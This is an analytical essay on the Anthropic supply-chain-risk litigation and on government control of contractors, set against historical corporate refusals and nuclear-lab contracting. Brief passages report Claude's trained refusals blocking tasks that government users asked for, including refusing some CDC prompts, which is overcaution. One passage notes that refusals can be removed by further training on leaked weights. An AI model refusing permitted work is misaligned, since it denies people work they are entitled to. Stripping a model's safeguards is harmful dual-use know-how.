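| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| The catch-all verb | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely because Anthropic criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
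| Procedures the department skipped | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
| Milder measures | No sign that the department considered any | The secretary could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation void, with a permanent injunction | Designation stands, 2–1 |

Congress passed the older statute because it feared that global supply chains would let enemies slip malicious code into military systems. The department's 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly and stubbornly for contract terms. Otherwise, the secretary could apply the label to any company he found too arrogant to trust. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary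 for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

The technical case for the designation mostly failed under Lin's questioning. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could do neither once the department had installed a model, and a week later Michael was arguing only that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin noted that the department tests each new version before using it, and that any maker of an opaque model could pose the same risk.

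The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, applies to anyone who might tamper with a product. It lists sabotage, data theft and "maliciously" adding unwanted functions, and ends with the words "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that this statute, too, covered only hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic deliberately controls how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that this is manipulation whatever the reason, though he accepted that the company had "noble intentions". The National Law Review explains that the judges thought Congress cared about what a supplier does to a product's function, and that they distinguished Lin's ruling instead of rejecting it because the word "adversary" in the older statute does imply hostility.

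The two courts also described the product differently. Lin stressed that the two disputed limits were contract terms. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas focused instead on the refusals Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such incident from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem with the agency's help, and nothing in the record suggested malice. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a model may refuse some tasks because of its training while the contract forbids others.

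Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, relying on the ordinary principle of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

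Henderson's reading fits the text better, although the majority has a point that Congress could have written "adversary" in 2018 and chose "any person". If "manipulate" includes every deliberate decision about how a product works, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing. In the National Law Review's examples, the majority's reading could make a software company a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying or because it sends out updates. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower threat.

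### Speech or a contract term

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for criticising it, so both courts had to decide what had caused the punishment.

Lin thought Anthropic's criticism explained the designation. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. She did not believe that Anthropic's insistence on the two limits was the reason, because they had been in place throughout the relationship without anyone calling them a security risk. Katsas's majority did not believe that Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety was the reason, because the company had campaigned for years without any retaliation and the department had kept seeking its business.

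Each argument rules out one cause on the grounds that it had been present all along. In the winter of 2025–26, the department began to insist on all lawful uses at nearly the same time as the quarrel became public, so the dates alone cannot separate the two causes. Lin had more evidence of hostility because she was reviewing more of the government's actions, including the president's ban across all agencies and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from private companies. A contract dispute explains why a military department would stop buying from a supplier, but not why the housing finance regulator stopped on the same day.

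Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). These are fair worries about depending on any AI company. They justify buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the department could do at any time, but the case was about how much further it could go.

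The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have protected the company from punishment. If officials think that way, other suppliers that refuse and then give in may still lose the business.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost the federal civilian market within days. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company, the Treasury removed Claude within a week, and the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all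 of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

The full set of measures was in effect for only a month before Lin suspended it. The D.C. Circuit noted that investors had since reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. Lin rightly thought that figures from after her injunction revealed little about the harm it had prevented, but they show that losing a $200 million agreement cannot by itself ruin a company of that size. The threat was Hegseth's order to other companies, which the government has now admitted he had no power to give.

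Part of that threat survives in a weaker form, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of the work its contractors do for it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But the National Law Review points out that contractors may not know whether the exclusion covers an accounting tool with Claude inside it, and that some may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

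The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from technology trade associations, the American Civil Liberties Union, former service secretaries, retired officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, whose arguments appear in earlier sections, also filed briefs. Rozenshtein had written that a company that refuses an agency forces it to explain itself to judges. That happened here, though the explanation satisfied only one of the two courts.

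On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It complained that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's first injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit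 ruled.

### The rivals' contracts

Anthropic's refusal would have hurt the department far more if it had no other suppliers. In July 2025 the same Pentagon office gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, matching Anthropic's. By December Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break.

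OpenAI's contract permits any lawful purpose, and its limit on autonomous weapons depends on what law and policy already require. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if policy changed. In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei called the safety layer OpenAI had negotiated "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day it took his customer, so his judgment deserves somewhat less weight.

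OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had, because it runs the model and its filters itself. Anthropic handed over a finished model that it could neither monitor nor switch off. If the department had mainly feared that a supplier could interrupt a military operation, OpenAI should have worried it more. Katsas's reading of "manipulate" would also cover OpenAI's filters, so the department could designate OpenAI whenever it wished. That could discourage OpenAI from using its right to terminate.

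Competition therefore raises *q*, the chance that the state gets its way despite a refusal. The refusal may still have achieved something. On 2 March, three days after the break, OpenAI and the department added their ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, which is close to one of Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI had much more leverage to ask for the ban while the department was fighting publicly over the same subject. Nobody has shown that the fight led to the clause, but the timing makes it likely.

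The department would find it much harder to avoid a limit that every supplier insisted on. But competitors who agree on what they will refuse to sell risk violating antitrust law, and each would gain by being the first to abandon the agreement.

### Holding back a release

The government can also obstruct a company that is not selling to it. In June 2026, officials brought about restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, but their legal basis is unclear. The Cairo Review did not report a court order, and the president's executive order that month created only a voluntary channel.

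Export-control law is the government's most plausible source of real authority over an AI model's release. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A licence requirement would not directly stop sales to Americans, but a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign might have to cut off everyone. Applying this requirement to a chatbot would raise the legal question of whether answering a foreigner's prompts exports the model or only its output.

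Informal government direction is hard to challenge in court because courts can normally review only an agency's final decisions. The government argued that Hegseth's post on X was not a final decision, but Lin disagreed because Hegseth had stated a settled position and demanded immediate compliance. A telephone call warning that a model is dangerous might do neither. A company that receives such a call must weigh the cost of a delay against the licences, permits and goodwill it will need next year, and most would probably accept the delay.

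### What the Defense Production Act can force

Hegseth never carried out his other threat. Lin treated it as evidence against him, since it implied that the company was essential to national defence, which is hard to square with calling it a security risk. But the threat may matter more in the long run than the designation, because if it were carried out, a company could not refuse at all.

Wilfully refusing a priority order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The part of the Act that Biden used on AI developers only lets the government collect information. The original 1950 law also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills without a statute authorizing it.

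An order to supply the version of Claude the military already had, but without the two limits, would be fairly close to the Act's normal use, because the product existed and the limits were terms of sale. Anthropic's best defence would have been the Commerce Department's rules for such orders, which let a supplier refuse one if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment. The government could reply that this phrase refers to matters like price and delivery, not to how the customer uses the product, or it could rewrite the rule.

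Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. The Defense Production Act's rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so changing its behaviour thoroughly means training a replacement, which the company could argue is a new product. The government could reply that Anthropic's business is training models and that the company has already made special versions for national security users. In 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which carmakers do not normally supply. But GM was already preparing to make them and did not contest the order, so the example is weak evidence of what an unwilling company must do.

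Retraining also raises a constitutional objection. Decisions about what a model will and will not write look much like editorial decisions, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Apple made a similar argument about computer code in 2016, but the case ended before a judge ruled on it.

Even with a lawful order, the government would be relying on resentful staff to train a system that its own testers cannot fully inspect. It would do better to obtain the weights and make the changes itself, since researchers with access to a model's weights have repeatedly removed its refusals with a small amount of further training. A law that lets officials demand weights, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, could therefore weaken a company's ability to refuse more than the Defense Production Act does.

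### Earlier refusals

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails without warrants, and the agency also gathered Americans' call records in bulk. AT&T cooperated, but Qwest, which served the western states, declined to hand over call records. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest's lawyers doubted the request was legal and suggested that the NSA ask the secret surveillance court for approval, but the agency did not.

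Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the NSA had punished the company by withholding contracts, and that the pressure began before the September 11 attacks. By then he was being prosecuted for insider trading, for which a jury convicted him in 2007, and he went to prison. He had sold shares while the company's prospects worsened, and nobody has proved that the prosecution was connected to the NSA. His claim about the contracts is more plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly his own account.

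Qwest's refusal protected its customers' records to some extent, but it did not stop the programme because the larger companies cooperated with the NSA. Journalists and an insider had more effect. The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, documents about a secret room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. In 2007 the administration put the wiretapping under the surveillance court, and Congress later authorised much of it by statute.

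The Electronic Frontier Foundation had sued AT&T, and a judge let the case proceed. Congress ended the case with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that the government had assured the company in writing that the programme was lawful. A judge dismissed dozens of them in 2009. AT&T paid no damages, and Qwest, which had refused to cooperate, got no reward for it. An executive who remembers this would reasonably conclude that it is safer to cooperate and keep the government's written assurance.

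In 2007 Congress passed a temporary law that let officials order companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Yahoo refused and challenged the orders it received as violations of the Fourth Amendment. It lost in the surveillance court in 2008 and again on appeal. The government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and Yahoo complied. Because the case was secret, the company could not tell its users that it had resisted. The public learned that Yahoo had brought the case only in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, and learned about the threatened fine in 2014.

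Yahoo's challenge arguably left the state stronger. In 2009 the appeal judges published a redacted opinion, so other companies considering a refusal could see that Yahoo's objections had failed. Yahoo did get a decision from judges, which could count as the system working, but it had to argue without seeing some of the government's classified evidence, and the public could not see any of it.

Apple did much better in 2016, when its case was public and the law against it was weaker. In February a magistrate judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law about court orders. Apple refused publicly and argued that Congress had never given the government that power. A judge in Brooklyn agreed in a separate case. In March, the day before the California hearing, the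 FBI said somebody else might be able to open the phone, and a week later it dropped the case.

Apple paid legal fees and took some abuse for refusing, including a call for a boycott from Trump, then a candidate. It avoided weakening its own security and kept the government from winning a precedent, but the FBI still read the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not fully explored its technical options before going to court.

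In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google announced that it would not renew its contract, and then published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon did not punish Google and still wanted its services. The contract was small compared with Google's advertising revenue, but leaving military work also meant giving up a chance at much larger cloud contracts.

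Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and became one of the military's main AI systems. Google gradually returned to military work. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge against weapons work, and that July it accepted its $200 million AI agreement. Google's withdrawal from Maven delayed the company more than it delayed the Pentagon, and it lasted only as long as employees had the bargaining power to insist on it. A company that can easily replace its engineers with other people or AI may not have to listen to them.

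Refusal alone did not make the state give up what it wanted in any of these cases. Refusing did little when other companies had the same data or skills, as with Qwest and Google. Apple had something nobody else was supposed to have, and the government needed an unexpected seller of hacking tools to get around the company. Secrecy helped the government in the Qwest and Yahoo cases, and publicity helped Apple. Anthropic's dispute was as public as Apple's, but the department could buy a substitute the same day. The government also treated Anthropic more harshly than it is known to have treated any of the other four companies.

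### What would settle it

A rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit would answer only the narrowest part of the question. If the court keeps the majority's reading of "manipulate," the secretary can exclude any AI supplier that builds in a limit he dislikes, and at best the company would lose only its military business. If the court adopts Henderson's reading, the department could still stop buying from a company that refuses, but it would have to use ordinary contracting rules to keep that company out of other contractors' work. Neither ruling would settle whether the president can compel a company to supply its AI. That would require a company to resist a Defense Production Act order, or Congress to decide whether the Act covers training a model.

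Evidence of how easily the department replaced Anthropic, which it was due to stop using by 30 September 2026, would also help. If it moved its classified work to other models without losing much, refusal by a single supplier is mostly symbolic while several companies make similar models. A slow or partial move would mean that the department had less freedom to punish Anthropic than it claimed.

While the department was defending the blacklist in court, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei, and according to news reports the NSA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's stronger model. The administration seems to have been willing to overlook the security risk for a product it could not easily buy elsewhere. Knowing whether the NSA accepted Anthropic's two limits to get Mythos would tell us more about a company's power to refuse than either ruling has so far.

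## Can the government control a contractor it depends on?

The American and British governments have long used private organisations to run their most dangerous secret work, so there is a good record of how much control they keep. That record is evidence about *r* in the earlier model, the chance that a company gets its way over the state's objections. Both governments have replaced the companies that ran their nuclear weapons sites, but they were much worse at noticing promptly what those companies were doing. SpaceX is a harder case, because it owns its spacecraft and employs the engineers who fly them. When the US government considered cancelling SpaceX's contracts in 2025, it found that it could not do without most of them.

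### How a contractor-operated site works

At a contractor-operated site, the government owns the buildings, the equipment and any nuclear material, and a single contractor runs the site under what the US calls a management and operating contract. The contractor may be a university, a non-profit, an arms company, or a new company set up by several of these. Contractors run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories this way.

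*National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the contract terms at the nuclear weapons sites. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the warheads, hires contractors to operate the sites. It pays their costs instead of a fixed price because it cannot define the work closely enough in advance. Each operator draws the money directly from federal accounts, and officials check afterwards whether the contract allowed each cost. The operator's profit is a separate fee. NNSA sets its expectations before each year begins and grades the operator at the end. The grade can determine how much of the fee the operator receives and sometimes whether it earns extra years on the contract.

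Contractors employ nearly everyone at the eight weapons sites. In fiscal year 2022 they had about 59,000 staff there, and NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees, or one for every 33 contractor staff. The agency still approves the operators' annual pay rises and benefit costs. When a contract changes hands, the new operator normally keeps most of the workforce, so the government can replace the management without losing the scientists.

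Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government bears most of the liability for nuclear accidents at these sites. It compensates the public up to a legal ceiling, even if the operator was at fault, although the department can fine a company for breaking nuclear safety rules. The Act covers only nuclear accidents, so if an AI system at a laboratory caused harm, the parties would have to rely on the contract and ordinary liability law.

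The government owns the weapon designs, but since the 1980s, universities and non-profits that run laboratories have usually been able to take ownership of their staff's inventions, while the government keeps a free licence to use them. Companies that run laboratories can get similar rights by waiver. When an outside company does joint research with a laboratory, the two sides negotiate who owns what and can keep the resulting data confidential for up to five years.

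An NNSA contract usually runs for five years, with options that can extend it to ten. The agency is then supposed to invite competing bids. GAO reports that few organisations can do the work, and that NNSA has sometimes extended a contract without competition, citing its own limited capacity to run a competition.

### DuPont and the University of California

This arrangement grew out of the Manhattan Project. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, persuaded the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont's executives remembered that critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War. They asked for protection against liability, accepted a fee of one dollar, gave up any patents and wanted to leave when the war ended. General Electric took over Hanford in September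 1946.

The Army depended heavily on DuPont's judgment during the Manhattan Project. The physicists' reactor design had 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's engineers left room for 2,004. In September 1944 the first reactor shut itself down soon after starting, because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Using the extra tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the problem. No Army officer could have settled that argument between engineers and physicists in advance. DuPont had little interest in exploiting the Army's dependence, since it was making no profit and wanted to leave the project. An AI company that hopes to sell to the government for decades has much more reason to exploit such dependence.

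The University of California handled payroll and purchasing for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, while the Army controlled security. The university ran the laboratory for 63 years without having to compete for the contract. After a series of security and management failures, the Department of Energy invited other bids, and in 2006 the contract went to a company that the university had formed with Bechtel and other engineering firms.

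In February 2014 a waste drum packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground waste repository and released radiation. NNSA withheld about nine-tenths of the fee the laboratory's operator could have earned that year and later reopened the contract to bids. In 2018 the contract went to another new company, in which the University of California was again a partner. The Energy Department could penalize and replace the operating company, but it has not yet run Los Alamos without the university.

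### What the auditors found

GAO put the Department of Energy's contract management on its list of high-risk government activities in 1990. GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration* attributes the listing to inadequate oversight, which left the department vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. About 90 percent of the department's budget went to contracts and large projects. Oversight has improved in places. According to GAO's *DOE's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*, the agency took the Office of Science, which pays for most of the non-weapons laboratories, off the list in 2009. NNSA and the office that cleans up old nuclear sites stayed on it.

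Supervision of contractors has become thin at the Energy Department's cleanup office. The office spends about 95 percent of its roughly $8 billion budget on contractors, who have about 25,000 workers, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO finds gaps in EM oversight of contractor performance*. Its own staff fell by a third between fiscal 2023 and 2025, and vacancy rates reached 45 percent, according to ExecutiveGov. The department therefore relies partly on contractors to find and report their own problems. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) found it unclear how officials judge whether these self-reporting systems work, because the department has no criteria for doing so.

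Checks on spending also come late. An audit published in 2026 covered costs that one weapons contractor claimed for fiscal 2016 to 2018, money it had drawn from the Treasury years earlier (Department of Energy, 2026). The government generally has six years to bring a claim under a contract, so an audit this late may find costs that the government can no longer recover. In 2021 the department's inspector general estimated that auditing its laboratory and site operators would cost $18.7 million a year, but now puts the figure at $43.7 million, ExecutiveGov reports.

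In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered changes that would reduce supervision further. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) counted 80 construction and equipment projects at contractor-run sites, which could cost up to $65.5 billion. The changes would allow officials to delegate approval of projects of up to $300 million and limit independent reviews of those between $300 million and $1 billion. The formal revision was on hold in March 2026, but the Office of Science had already delegated approval of 20 projects to laboratory directors, who work for the contractors. Officials expect the changes to save time and money, but it is too early to know whether they will. GAO warned that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and let problems go unnoticed for longer.

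Most of these findings concern money and deadlines. GAO has not found that an operator built a weapon the government did not want, or refused to build one it did. The audits suggest that NNSA has mostly kept firm control of policy even when it lost track of costs. But the same shortage of expert officials would matter more with advanced AI, where the contractor would be making claims about what a model can do and whether it is safe. Officials eventually learn of a bad cost estimate from the budget, but they might not discover that a safety estimate was wrong until the model is in use.

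### Sandia's campaign to keep its contract

Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. The telephone company AT&T ran it without profit from 1949 until 1993, when Martin Marietta won a competition for the contract. Martin Marietta soon became part of Lockheed Martin, and the government extended the contract in 1998 and 2003 without inviting other bids. The contract was due to end in September 2012.

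DOE Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) describes how Sandia set up a team in 2009 to win another contract extension without competition. The team wanted seven more years and the chance to earn another twelve. It drew up a list of people who could influence the decision and a schedule for approaching them. Sandia also hired consultants, including the firm of Heather Wilson, a former member of Congress from New Mexico, and two former NNSA employees, at least one of whom had helped oversee the laboratory, as Time reported. One consultant advised Lockheed to lobby Congress aggressively but keep a low profile. Senior managers then met the head of NNSA and a member of New Mexico's congressional delegation.

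The Sandia contract was worth about $2.4 billion a year, and as far as the inspector general could determine, money from it paid for the campaign to stop the government from looking for a better operator. Federal law forbids contractors to spend federal money on lobbying for a contract. Sandia's lawyer had warned in 2004 that nobody could tolerate "even the suspicion" of such spending, but in a 2010 email an official cited the earlier extensions as precedents for it.

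Sandia replied that any contractor hoping to continue a long relationship does this kind of thing, and that the government needed the information to make a good decision. The second point has some merit, because the operator knows more than anyone else about how well the laboratory runs. But for the same reason, the government can't easily check the operator's advice on whether to replace it, so that advice has little value.

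On 21 August 2015 Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed subsidiary that ran the laboratory, agreed to pay $4,790,042. The Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015) dates the alleged conduct to 2008–2012 and notes that the company did not admit liability. According to Courthouse News, the company conceded that it had "acted too early and too independently". The payment was about 0.2 percent of one year's contract value, but a larger share of the operator's fee, the part Lockheed could keep.

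Lockheed got part of what it wanted in March 2014, a year after NNSA's local office had accused the laboratory of improper lobbying. The department announced another extension without competition, for two years with an option for a third, while NNSA prepared to invite bids. Nobody has shown that the lobbying caused the extension, and NNSA had little alternative because it had not organised a competition in time. NNSA then chose a subsidiary of Honeywell, which took over in May 2017, about four and a half years after Lockheed's contract was originally due to end.

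The case partly supports those who fear capture. The operator broke the rules for years and kept its contract for longer than planned. But federal officials caught it, made it pay and replaced it, and the laboratory carried on with largely the same staff. The investigation began when officials read the laboratory's files on its consultants. A government that buys access to a private company's model would have no similar right to read the company's emails unless the contract granted it.

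### Britain takes its warhead factory back

Lockheed Martin was also the main owner of the consortium that ran the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. The Ministry of Defence handed AWE's operation to a contractor in 1993 and awarded a 25-year contract to a new consortium in 1999. By 2020 Lockheed held 51 percent of that consortium, and the engineering group Jacobs and the outsourcing company Serco held 24.5 percent each.

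On 1 July 2019 the ministry used a contract clause that let it consider other arrangements early. In November 2020 it announced that it would take AWE back, and on 1 July 2021 AWE became a public body that the ministry wholly owns. The contract would otherwise have run until 2025.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) Written Ministerial Statement* (2020) presented the change as a way to simplify the ministry's relationship with AWE, respond faster and invest in staff, technology and buildings, and promised better value for taxpayers. The defence secretary, Wallace (2020), told Parliament that the contractor had brought stability. But *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, interpreted the decision as an admission that the model was not working. Three large construction projects had run late and over budget, a court had fined AWE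 £1 million over an electrical accident, and a 2016 renegotiation meant to give the ministry stronger incentives had not solved the problem. Britain's National Audit Office found the new terms "not well suited" to long and complicated building projects.

The reversal was fairly easy legally because the ministry had always owned the land and the assets, and one company, AWE plc, employed the staff. The ministry only had to take over that company from its shareholders. The Office for Nuclear Regulation still describes AWE as the employer and licence holder, working under a contract with the ministry. The costs of the transfer included a government guarantee for one of AWE's pension schemes (UK Parliament, 2022). The staff union Prospect also complained in *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021) that AWE had failed to consult its workers.

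RUSI's more troubling point is that the ministry had lost so much nuclear expertise that it depended on AWE staff on loan to fill its own specialist jobs. AWE's employees were therefore helping the ministry decide what to ask AWE for. Taking over the shares gave the ministry no new experts, but it did give the state a more direct role in supervising AWE. UKGI's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* explains that the private shareholders previously oversaw AWE's management under contract, and that a government body now shares that role with the ministry.

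Britain shows that a state can take back control of very sensitive work within two years, without a crisis. It is weaker evidence that a state could do the same with an AI company. Warhead specialists have only one lawful customer in Britain, so most of them had nowhere else to take their skills. AI researchers could leave for a competitor the same week as a takeover, and the ministry would own only what they had already built.

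### SpaceX and the threat to ground Dragon

SpaceX launches American military satellites and carries NASA's astronauts, but the government does not own the company's factories or rockets. On 5 June 2025, during a quarrel over a budget bill with Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, President Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions would be to end Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Musk answered that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that takes crews and cargo to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

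Dragon was then the only American spacecraft NASA could rely on to carry astronauts to the station, and the alternative was a seat on Russia's Soyuz. NASA had tried to avoid relying on one company by hiring two in 2014 to build crew capsules. Boeing got the larger contract, at $4.2 billion against SpaceX's $2.6 billion, but its capsule developed thruster faults and helium leaks on its first flight with a crew in 2024. NASA sent the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts came home on a Dragon in March 2025.

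The Trump administration then examined whether it could carry out its threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to list their SpaceX contracts and look for possible cuts. The officials concluded that most of the contracts were too critical to the agencies' work to cancel. The Washington Post had reported in June that NASA and Pentagon officials were urging SpaceX's competitors to develop their own rockets and spacecraft faster.

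The Pentagon also buys launches from more than one company. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned missions among three companies, giving 28 to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance (ULA) and 7 to Blue Origin. But a second supplier helps only if it can deliver, and the Space Force had recently moved some GPS satellites from ULA to SpaceX because ULA's new rocket was late.

The government could still have hurt SpaceX by withholding the federal licences it needs to launch or the permission it needs to use radio frequencies, but doing so would have grounded the government's own satellites. SpaceX could not easily abandon the government either. Musk had said that week that NASA would provide only about $1.1 billion of the $15.5 billion in revenue he expected that year, but the NASA figure does not include revenue from the Pentagon.

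Nobody carried out either threat, so the episode cannot show who would have won. It explains why the administration treated SpaceX and Anthropic so differently. Trump threatened both companies' government business after their leaders had criticised or resisted him. He backed away from SpaceX, which he could not replace, and blacklisted Anthropic, which he thought he could. When the government depends on a company, it is less able to compel that company, which lowers *q* in the earlier model, and more exposed to its demands, which raises *r*. People who want AI companies to be able to refuse the government, and also want the government to be able to control them, are asking for opposite changes in that dependence.

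| | US nuclear laboratory | AWE before 2021 | SpaceX's Dragon | AI model in the Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the essential equipment | Government | Government | SpaceX | Government owns the laboratory computers and much of the data; the company owns the model |
| Who employs the experts | Operator, though they usually stay when it changes | AWE plc, which the contractor owned | SpaceX | Laboratory operator and AI company |
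| The government's way out | Choose another operator | Take over AWE plc | Pay for another spacecraft, which takes years | Change to another company's model |
| Has it worked? | Yes, slowly | Yes, in two years | Not in 2025 | Untested |

### The Genesis Mission

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), the order President Trump issued on 24 November 2025, compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models to automate and speed up research. It also lets the Secretary of Energy put a political appointee in charge of daily operations. Because contractors run nearly all the laboratories, this leaves few protected civil servants between that appointee and the people doing the work, which is the gap that worries Michaels.

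The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission by July 2026, with over $5 billion in federal commitments. Most of the goals are civilian, such as finding treatments for childhood cancer and running the electricity grid more cheaply, but the NNSA and the Department of War plan to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. By October the programme had 297 research projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

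The companies' role has grown just as fast. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (Department of Energy, 2025) lists the signatories of the department's first memorandums of understanding, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The department launched a consortium in February 2026, and by July it included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 outside organisations. The Department of Energy (2026) valued the partners' contributions by then at more than $800 million.

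On 8 October eleven companies promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* (2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. In the Hamiltonian Journal, Pham had described the mission as a laboratory platform with no way to bring in private industry's scale. The pledges make that description look out of date, but they came without the independent audits and expiry date that he wanted for his own consortium.

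The companies pledged credits and tools, and the White House has not said how long the pledges last or how anyone calculated their value, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. If the companies used their list prices, the credits may cost them far less than $2.4 billion. Free credits can still create dependence. A laboratory that spends two years building its experiments around one company's model will find it expensive to leave when the credits run out, and the company can then set a price.

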